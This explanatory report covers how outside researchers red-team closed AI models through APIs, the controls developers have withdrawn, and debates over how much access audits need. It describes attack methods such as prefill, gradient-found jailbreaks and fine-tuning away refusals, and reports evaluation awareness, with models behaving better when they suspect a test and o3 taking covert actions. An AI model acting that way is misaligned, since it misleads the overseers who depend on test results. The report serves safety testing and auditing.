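# Limits of Closed Model Interfaces for Adversarial Testing of AI Systems

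## How outsiders test a closed model, and what the interface lets them set

A closed model is an AI model whose developer does not release its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), so others can use it only by sending requests to the developer's computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sell this kind of access. Programs send text and settings to the models and receive answers, both in fixed formats, through an application programming interface (API). Most outside researchers who test how such a model behaves under attack use the same API as paying customers.

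Outsiders test a closed model by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave in order to find its failures before others do. A tester writes prompts meant to draw out something the developer has forbidden, sends them, often many times each, and counts the failures. The result is usually reported as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of prompts that succeed at least once. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each, and five of the prompts produce the forbidden behaviour on two of their ten tries. The rate is then 1 per cent of attempts but 5 per cent of prompts, so testers have to state which one they are reporting.

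The developer designs the interface and can change or close it, and closing is routine. Claude Opus 4 went on sale on 22 May 2025, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), all ordinary requests to it have returned an error since 15 June 2026, though researchers can apply for continued access. Ordinary customers therefore had less than thirteen months to repeat a published test of that model.

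### From the tester's text to the displayed reply

A tester who wants to know whether a model will write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password, can control more of the request through the API than through a public app. The request can begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In a public app, the developer or the business that built the app writes the system prompt, and the tester usually cannot read or edit it. Through the API, the tester can write it or leave it out. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to Claude, the tester can also write the earlier conversation, including the model's own turns, so a test can start at the fifth turn of a conversation that never took place. The tester also lists the tools the model may call and chooses which model will answer.

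That name does not always refer to one fixed model. On OpenAI's list, for example, chat-latest means whichever model ChatGPT currently offers its paying users. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the model behind that name on 7 October and 24 November 2026.

A safety classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or answers and can block them, may read the text before it reaches the main model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs such classifiers on the request and again while the model writes its answer. The tester cannot adjust the classifiers or see their scores. After a block, the tester gets the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a blocked request still returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, so a script that looks only for error codes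 will record the block as an answer. The model itself can also refuse, and the script has to check the text of the reply to detect that.

Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories where it measures few false alarms, including biology. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let API customers request moderation scores for both the input and the output, which arrive with the answer. The *Changelog* does not identify them as the scores OpenAI uses to block requests.

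Text that passes goes to the model, where the tester can't see what happens. The model computes a score for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A reasoning model uses the same process to write out intermediate steps before it writes the answer. The tester can influence this stage only through the settings defined in the next pages.

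An output classifier can cut an answer off partway, leaving the tester with only the first part. Customers of some Claude models can ask in advance for a substitute model to try any refused request, and testers who do this have to check which model wrote each reply. OpenAI has added another layer for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. On some requests, this layer checks for misaligned conduct while the agent works and can stop the conversation for review.

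Finally, the interface returns the reply, the stop reason and some counts. Since May 2026, Anthropic has reported how many of the billed tokens were used for reasoning, so a tester can see how much a Claude model reasoned even when the interface doesn't return the reasoning itself.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model family splits text into tokens in its own way, and developers also change the method. Claude Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens than its predecessor did.

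The raw score that the model gives to a possible next token is its logit, written $z_i$ for token $i$. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To draw a token at random, the sampler first turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every token $j$ in the model's vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that makes the choice more or less random. Dividing one probability by another makes its role plainer:

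$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits. Temperature scales every gap by the same factor, so it never changes which token ranks first.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that only three tokens could open the reply to the phishing request: "I", as in "I can't help with that", with a logit of 4; "Sure", with a logit of 1; and "Here", with a logit of 0.

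| Temperature | "I" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

The two compliant openings together account for about one draw in 360 at the lowest of these temperatures and more than one in four at the highest. How much the setting changes the results of real tests has to be measured. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software by convention takes the token with the highest logit.

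Two further settings shorten the list of tokens before the sampler draws one. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example at temperature 1, "I" alone passes 0.9, so a top-p of 0.9 forces the reply to start with it. A top-p of 0.95 also allows "Sure". In its guide to the Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic told customers to set temperature or top-p but not both.

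A tester who leaves these settings alone gets the developer's defaults, which can change. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, so the sampler could discard the least likely tokens making up as much as 1 per cent of the probability at each step, rather than 0.1 per cent. Customers could still set the old value themselves. Until February 2025, new prompts in Anthropic's web console started at temperature 0, while the API default was 1, so by default the same prompt ran at a different temperature in each.

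Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose or considered. For "Sure" at temperature 1 the value is ln 0.047, or about −3.07. Logarithms are convenient because they add. For a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the sum measures how likely the whole reply was. An interface that offers log-probabilities returns the value for each chosen token and, if asked, for a few of the runners-up. In the example a single request would then show the tester that "Sure" had a 4.7 per cent chance, even if the model in fact refused. Without log-probabilities the tester has to send the same request again and again, and would need about 21 tries on average to see "Sure" once.

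### Prefill, reasoning effort and the text of the reasoning

Prefill is text that the tester writes as the start of the model's reply and that the model then continues. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the reply prefilled as "The best answer is (" so that a letter naturally comes next. The tester chooses the prefilled text in place of the sampler, so the model's own probabilities determine only the text that follows.

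The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, and several of OpenAI's models have also had a level called "none", which switches reasoning off. A level doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. Opus 5.5, for example, tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 did at the same level. The default level also differs between models. OpenAI set it to medium for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and back to medium for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists high as the default for Claude Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A comparison of two models "at default settings" may therefore test them at different levels of effort.

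The raw chain of thought is everything the model writes while reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. Starting with the Claude 4 models of May 2025, Anthropic returned a summary by default and included the full text only in encrypted form, for the API to use in later turns. More recent models return no reasoning text unless the customer requests it, and then they return a summary. Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the reply is not a reliable workaround. On Opus 5.5, the classifiers may decline such a request under a separate category, "reasoning_extraction".

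### Three depths of access

Researchers classify access by how much of the model a tester can see and change. With black-box access, a tester sees only outputs. Grey-box access also lets the tester see or change some of the internals. White-box access lets the tester see and change all of them, including the weights and the intermediate values the model computes to produce each logit. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An ordinary API account for a closed model gives black-box access. If the developer also offers log-probabilities, the access is slightly closer to grey-box, because they reveal numbers that the text does not contain.

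Fine-tuning fits the scheme badly because customers who train a model further on chosen examples through an API change weights they never see. OpenAI launched one form of this, reinforcement fine-tuning, in May 2025, and its *Deprecations* (2026) now has a section on timelines for self-serve fine-tuning. Depth of access is also separate from safeguards, because a developer can supply a reduced-safeguard model, one without refusal training or classifiers, through a purely black-box interface.

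### Controls withdrawn or restricted since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have both narrowed what customers can set or see. The table lists the developer-documented changes that are relevant to testing. "Forced tool use" is a setting that requires a model to call a tool instead of answering in text. "Edited history" means changing an earlier part of a conversation, such as the system prompt, and sending back reasoning that the model produced after that part.

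| Date | Developer | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Default output has a summary in place of the raw reasoning |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Customers may set temperature or top-p, not both |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error on any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k; no reasoning text by default |
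| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same limits as Opus 4.7 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning always on; no prefill; raw reasoning never comes back |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Error on non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and on a fixed token budget for reasoning |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Customers can switch reasoning off only at high effort or below |
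| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | No forced tool use; error on edited history for new accounts |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No custom temperature or top-p, no log-probabilities, no "none" effort |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning always on; no forced tool use |
| 28 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No forced tool use; customers can switch off only the reasoning at the start of a reply, and only at high effort or below |
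| 7 Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Temperature, top-p, top-k and prefill can each return an error; no reasoning text by default |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Error on edited history for every account |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | New handling of reasoning after edits to a conversation's beginning, and of the field for top-level instructions |

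OpenAI's restrictions predate its one clear entry about them. The *Changelog* item for the release of GPT-5, in August 2025, does not mention sampling, and some customers learned of the limits from error messages. One of them, in the OpenAI developer forum post *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, listed temperature as unsupported on the reasoning models o3 and o4 and on the GPT-5 family. Another, in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, tested the settings one by one on gpt-5-chat-latest, a version without a reasoning-effort setting, and found that it accepted temperature and top-p but not log-probabilities.

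With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, switching reasoning off brought the missing controls back, at least for a while. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer who sent requests at temperature 0 with reasoning effort set to "none" reported that GPT-5.1 still returned log-probabilities but GPT-5.2 had stopped a few days earlier. A reply in the same thread reported that GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but an empty list of alternatives, and treated this as a fault to be fixed. These are users' accounts of a few requests, so they are weaker evidence than documentation. But the *Changelog* has no entry for either change, and customers could not tell whether the changes were faults or deliberate policy. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level, so its users cannot restore the controls by switching reasoning off.

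Some services ignore a tester's settings without returning an error. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models, states that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. A tester who ran a series at five temperatures through OpenRouter would get five sets of results from the same setting. Reasoning can also be removed without notice. When a tester switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older Claude model partway through a conversation, the API removes the reasoning that the older model cannot read, and Anthropic reports the removal only to customers who ask for this in their request.

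Among the models on sale in December 2026, GPT-6.2 has an entry from OpenAI that mentions neither temperature nor log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether Astra's limits apply to it. Anthropic's older models still accept sampling settings. Haiku 4.5 takes temperature or top-p, and Sonnet 4.6 evidently still takes a custom temperature, because Anthropic warned in November that text from such requests might lack its watermark. But version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python software kit, released in August, dropped all three sampling parameters from its methods for sending messages. Anthropic is also retiring older models, with Sonnet 4.5 scheduled for 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 for 22 January 2027.

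## Four views on how much access testing needs

Many public interfaces no longer offer log-probabilities, prefill or a free choice of temperature. How much this matters depends on what a test is meant to establish, and testers disagree about that. Some researchers think that no number of requests sent to a model can support a claim that it is safe. Others think that testers should examine the product people use, and that sending it requests is the natural way to do so. OpenAI and several policy researchers would keep the public interface narrow and give selected testers more access. A group of researchers who test products already on sale give priority to getting permission for testing, because companies' terms forbid much of what a tester does.

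### Queries alone cannot support a safety claim

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the fullest case for deeper access. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter.
2. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists. Without further assumptions, it cannot show that none exists.
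3. Testers who can see and change a model's internals have stronger ways to find failures, and can gather some evidence that a failure is absent.
4. Testers who know how the developer built the model know better where to look.
5. So a rigorous audit needs white-box access. It also needs documents, data and the developer's own test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

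Queries can guarantee little about a model's behaviour. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from a record of ordinary use, and none produces a forbidden answer. The tester can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would produce one. But this holds only if future prompts resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker looks for prompts unlike them.

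Most of the argument concerns what testers can do with a model's internals. Testers who have the weights can compute gradients, which show how to change an input so that a forbidden answer becomes more likely. This works much better than trial and error against image classifiers. Gradients are harder to use against language models, because a prompt consists of separate tokens and cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways to do it. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones.

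That example also shows that testers don't always need a closed model's weights, since the researchers succeeded without them. But an attack borrowed from another model works only if both models have the same weakness. If it fails, testers learn little about whether a better attack would succeed.

Casper and colleagues concede that some attacks that need only queries are competitive against language models, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective ones. But they argue that different methods find different attacks. People write readable prompts, whereas gradient methods often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a tester who only writes prompts would probably never find. Testers with white-box access can also alter the model's intermediate values (activations) instead of the input, which makes some failures easier to find. In image models,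 resistance to attacks on the activations has correlated with resistance to attacks on the input.

Internals might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one who can see the model's activations can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. However, a classifier may fail just because it is a bad classifier, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect.

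They add that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo most of a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who can fine-tune the model can see which harmful abilities remain. They also say that a tester who can only send queries cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Even when Anthropic's interface reports a block, the tester doesn't learn what the model would have written.

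Casper and colleagues want developers to give auditors this access without handing over the weights. An auditor could send code to run on the developer's computers and get back the results, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors visit nuclear plants. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would address the remaining risks. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. They think a weak audit can do harm by creating trust in a model that may not deserve it.

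*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a newer argument based on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests, a good result may describe only its behaviour in tests. A tester who sends queries and reads answers usually can't see whether the model noticed the test, and can't remove the suspicion and run the test again. A tester with deeper access can try both. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, took covert actions more often after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test.

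Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This conclusion goes further than its evidence, which comes from particular models and tests. Evaluation awareness is also mainly a problem for good results, because if a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test, the tester has still found a failure.

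Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, relevant tools and activations. Some developers can steer a model's internals so that it treats a test as real use, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Outside evaluators of such a model should get equivalent steering.

The most general demand is for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get whatever kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. But parity alone would reward a developer for examining its own models less closely, because it would then owe outsiders less access, so the minimum list has to guarantee much of the access. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it works with the leading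 developers on pre-release tests and would be among the evaluators to benefit.

### The deployed system is the thing to test

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) settle on black-box access by ruling out kinds of evidence that an auditor can't firmly attribute to the system under audit. They rule out training data alone because developers can use the same data to build models that behave very differently. They rule out a description of the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its weights, for the same reason.

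They still consider such material useful. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who examined the training procedure earlier might have made the company justify that weighting, but could not have predicted exactly how the finished system would behave.

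Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because auditors can answer their questions only by examining the trained model, and querying it is the least intrusive way to do so. They compare such access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights could also inspect every component.

Queries also have practical advantages. They expose few trade secrets, and they let the auditor test situations that have not happened yet, even before the system is released. The same test works on different systems and keeps working after a developer changes the architecture, so auditors can standardise it. AI systems are also easier to test this way than people are. A hiring program will process as many applications as the auditor sends, but to test a company's hiring staff, the auditor would have to gather them all, hand them sample applications and trust them not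 to change their behaviour during the test.

According to Cen and Alur, the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is plausible for a tool that scores job applications, but much less so for a language model that may recognise a test and could then do what Cen and Alur fear from the hiring staff. They also leave for future work the problem of how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects the deployed system's behaviour.

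Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need access to the whole training process, but they do not claim that queries are always enough. An auditor cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and may also need log-probabilities or related open models.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) supports the stronger claim, that queries are often enough. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers, and concluded that basic querying was sufficient for many evaluations at the time. One interviewee saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" left in such tests. The researchers also thought it important to move beyond these tests as models became more capable.

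To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Write $f$ for the AI system, $S$ for the set of inputs that matter, and $\ell(f(x), x)$ for the harm in the system's answer to input $x$. A rule that no answer may be more harmful than $\eta$ then becomes

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta \le 0$$

The auditor presumes that the system complies unless the evidence against it is strong enough. For this rule, one sufficiently harmful answer is enough. But no number of harmless answers can establish that the maximum is below $\eta$ unless the auditor tries every input in $S$ or assumes something about the untested ones. Casper and colleagues raise the same objection to queries, in different notation.

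A rule about averages is easier to check. Suppose that a regulator limits the average harm over inputs from a known distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(f(x), x)\right] - \eta \le 0$$

The auditor can then sample inputs from $D$ and estimate the average as precisely as the budget permits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor can estimate the rates it concerns in this way, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access for these audits. The law is their main example, and they mention adversarial testing of chatbots only briefly, so their case for queries is strongest for systems that nobody is trying to trick.

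The starting presumption also affects whether developers have a reason to offer more access. A developer gains nothing by supplying evidence to auditors who already presume compliance, but if they presume non-compliance, the developer has to supply enough evidence to change the auditors' minds and may offer deeper access to do so. Cen and Alur would have developers give every auditor query access, plus whatever else the particular test requires.

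### What a model could do, and what its users can make it do

Casper and colleagues want to find the worst a model could do, while a tester who attacks the product as sold learns what today's users can make it do. These can be completely different, because a model may contain a great deal of information about a dangerous subject while its safeguards stop every customer from extracting it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and applies it to test design. For a claim about capability, the tester should use the setup most likely to draw out the model's best performance, with suitable tools and a generous budget. Refusals only obscure the result. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token budget in a simulated cyberattack exercise from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per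 cent. It was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

A test meant to support a claim about safeguards has to leave them on, and OpenAI recommends that the test match the attacker. If the attackers are ordinary customers, a tester with an ordinary account works under the same limits. A realistic test still takes skill and effort. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built software to apply it repeatedly. If they had tried only simple prompts, they would have learned only how well the safeguards resist simple prompts.

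This difference in aims explains only part of the dispute. Casper and colleagues hold that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that customers will only ever query, because access to the internals helps testers search. A tester who finds a piece of text through gradient search can send it through the public interface to see whether it works there. Customers cannot alter activations, however, so a harmful answer obtained that way is evidence only about what the model contains. The result would start to matter to users if someone stole the weights, the developer began to sell fine-tuning, or an attacker found another route to the same behaviour.

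Apollo Research instead asks what a model does of its own accord when nobody attacks it and it believes nobody is watching. OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for that.

### A narrow public interface, with more for vetted testers

Bucknall and Trager propose that developers offer outside researchers "structured access", a controlled arrangement that usually works through an API. Keeping a model behind a controlled interface helps its developer prevent misuse and protect its business, but outside researchers still need to examine the model, and different projects need different kinds of access. Under the proposal, researchers would get only the access their project needs, and the most sensitive kinds would go only to people the developer has good reason to trust.

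Their survey of papers shows how much these needs vary. Of the 15 papers on evaluation, five relied on an API alone. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internals) did so. The figures partly reflect the access researchers could get, because a project that needed more than an API offered would either use another model or never happen. The interviews suggest this was common. Seven of the 12 researchers, all based mainly at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined whether they could take on a project.

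A lack of information can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the model had never been trained that way.

They propose a research API with five features on top of ordinary querying:

- clear information about each model and its training
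- logits and a choice of sampling methods
- continued access to old versions
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Public interfaces have since given users less control over sampling, and developers retire old models quickly. Bucknall and Trager propose giving access to the more sensitive features only to researchers who have established trust, for instance by signing confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could decide each case.

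OpenAI already works in roughly this way, though without such a board. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers by default get models that the company intends for the public or considers ready for production, and they get deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, organisations assessing biological and cyber risks tested models with and without safeguards, and several others could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI has since said that it shares reasoning where testers need it to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, have used this access since GPT-5. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

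OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of testing the model. For gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, it ran fine-tuning experiments to estimate how harmful an attacker could make them. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such work. OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside experts over several weeks and changed the fine-tuning process on their advice. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they depend on the developer for the data.

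In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, want to make such arrangements easier to specify and compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. The paper proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

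| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions from different points in training and to reduced-safeguard models; raw chain of thought; a switch for the safety classifiers | System prompt; intended behaviour; dual-use and excluded topics in the training data; safeguards and their performance; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
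| AL2 | Fine-tuning without filters; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Settings used in deployment; configuration of tools and data access; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines; full access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data; design of the software around agents; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | Large jumps in capability where the release decision depends on the results; cases where privacy tools can reliably protect the model |

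Papers use "black-box" to mean different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it includes reduced-safeguard models, raw reasoning and the ability to turn classifiers on or off, none of which ordinary customers get. Someone who can test only the commercial product has less than AL1 access. Charnock and colleagues doubt that such a tester can measure capability reliably, because safeguards may hide what the model can do and request limits may keep samples too small. Cen and Alur use "black-box" to mean access to inputs and outputs only. So two testers can disagree about whether black-box access is sufficient because they define it differently, even if they agree about each particular test.

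Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers, partly because companies have offered parts of it before, including log-probabilities, some control of sampling and fine-tuning on customers' own data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given government testers in the UK and the US details of their safeguards, such as classifier scores. These examples show that AL2 is technically feasible, but not that developers still want to offer it. Customers of GPT-6 Astra get neither log-probabilities nor a choice of temperature. Even AL1 would give some evaluators more access than they have had, since outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

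Charnock and colleagues differ from Apollo Research on activations. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to them as part of a minimum standard, while Charnock and colleagues put full access at AL3, which they describe as more experimental. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They leave the question of when evaluators need deeper access to future work, so a developer that adopted their levels would still have to decide which jumps in capability count as significant.

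### Permission comes first

All these proposals help only people who are free to test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many researchers are not. Outside researchers have found many unexpected flaws in AI products after release, and the companies benefit from learning about them. But the companies' terms of service forbid eliciting many of the outputs these researchers look for. A company can close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or take legal action. Researchers who need the same account for the rest of their work therefore have a reason to avoid the most sensitive tests or not report what they find.

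Companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider them an inadequate substitute. The company chooses the participants and may favour people who share its values or know its staff. The programmes also have too little money and admit too narrow a range of people. So Longpre and colleagues ask the major developers to commit in advance to protecting good-faith testing.

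The protection has two parts. A legal safe harbour would shield researchers from legal action if they follow the rules for testing and reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because even with legal protection they can't keep testing through a suspended account.

Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from the US Department of Justice's guidance on security research. The researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to promote safety. They extend the definition beyond security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

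Attackers may pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts, or offer a transparent way to contest a suspension. University vetting would still exclude some people, but the company would no longer decide who tests its models.

Longpre and colleagues give plausible but thin evidence that researchers hold back. They cite a report of suspensions without warning, and otherwise draw on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They describe an incentive to test text instead of images or tool use, because findings on those would be more provocative, and a tendency to share results only with close contacts. They do not estimate how many projects researchers have dropped. They also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that four had a partial safe harbour and none had a complete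 one.

A safe harbour would not add any settings to the interface. Longpre and colleagues accept, citing Casper and colleagues, that rigorous testing also needs deep access. They note, for instance, that a tester often can't tell whether a filter, the model or the app stopped an answer. But only a few selected organisations get deep access, whereas a safe harbour could cover any researcher who follows the rules.

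### Where the views part

**Settings.** Bucknall and Trager want testers to control sampling because it can greatly affect a model's behaviour. A tester who cares only about the product as sold can reply that if customers can't change the temperature, results at other temperatures don't show how the model behaves for them. How much this matters depends on how much results change with the temperature, system prompt or reasoning effort.

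The case for black-box testing depends on the tester querying the same system that people use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly between an early test and its release. A model with reduced safeguards differs from the product by design, so it is better for measuring capability but worse for measuring what a customer can obtain.

**Failures found with deeper access.** Casper and colleagues show that white-box access gives testers more methods. That does not establish how many serious failures those methods reveal that a patient tester limited to queries would have missed. The closed-model examples that Apollo Research cites come from developers' own tests or from joint work with developers.

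Bucknall and Trager consider the spread of dangerous capabilities one of the most significant barriers to wider access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with safeguards that other industries already use. If Charnock and colleagues are wrong, the argument for keeping access narrow becomes much stronger.

**Who decides**

Under its current policy, OpenAI decides whether an evaluation needs deeper access. Apollo Research would require developers to justify giving outside testers less access than their own staff. Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent board decide, and Longpre and colleagues would let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for testers. Cen and Alur would have the law's starting presumption determine which side must produce the evidence.

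## Does the sampling setting change what a test finds?

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, so a tester who raises it should see more of a model's rare failures. Simple arithmetic suggests the effect could be enormous. Experiments have found effects ranging from large to almost zero, and nearly all of them used open-weight models, where anyone can set the temperature freely.

### One refusal at four temperatures

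Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 99 times in 100 at temperature 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the reply as a choice between two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. Refusal is then 99 times as probable as compliance. Temperature divides the gap between the two logits, so at temperature $T$

$$\frac{p_{\text{refuse}}}{p_{\text{comply}}} = 99^{1/T}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + 99^{1/T}}$$

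At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1. At temperature 2 it is the square root of 99, just under 10 to 1.

A tester will usually send the prompt more than once. If each try has a probability $p$ of producing compliance, it has a probability $1-p$ of producing a refusal. When the tries are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all $k$ tries end in refusal is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one compliant answer is

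$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Temperature | Chance of compliance on one try | Chance of at least one in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1% | about 29,400 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 63% | 299 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 99% | 66 |
| 2 | 0.091 | nearly 100% | 32 |

If two testers each send the same prompt to the same model 100 times, the one using temperature 0.5 will almost certainly report only refusals, while the one using temperature 2 will almost certainly see the model comply, probably about nine times.

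### What 300 tries without a failure can show

Testers of well-guarded models often see no failures at all, and then need to know how high the true rate could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a run of $n$ refusals would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

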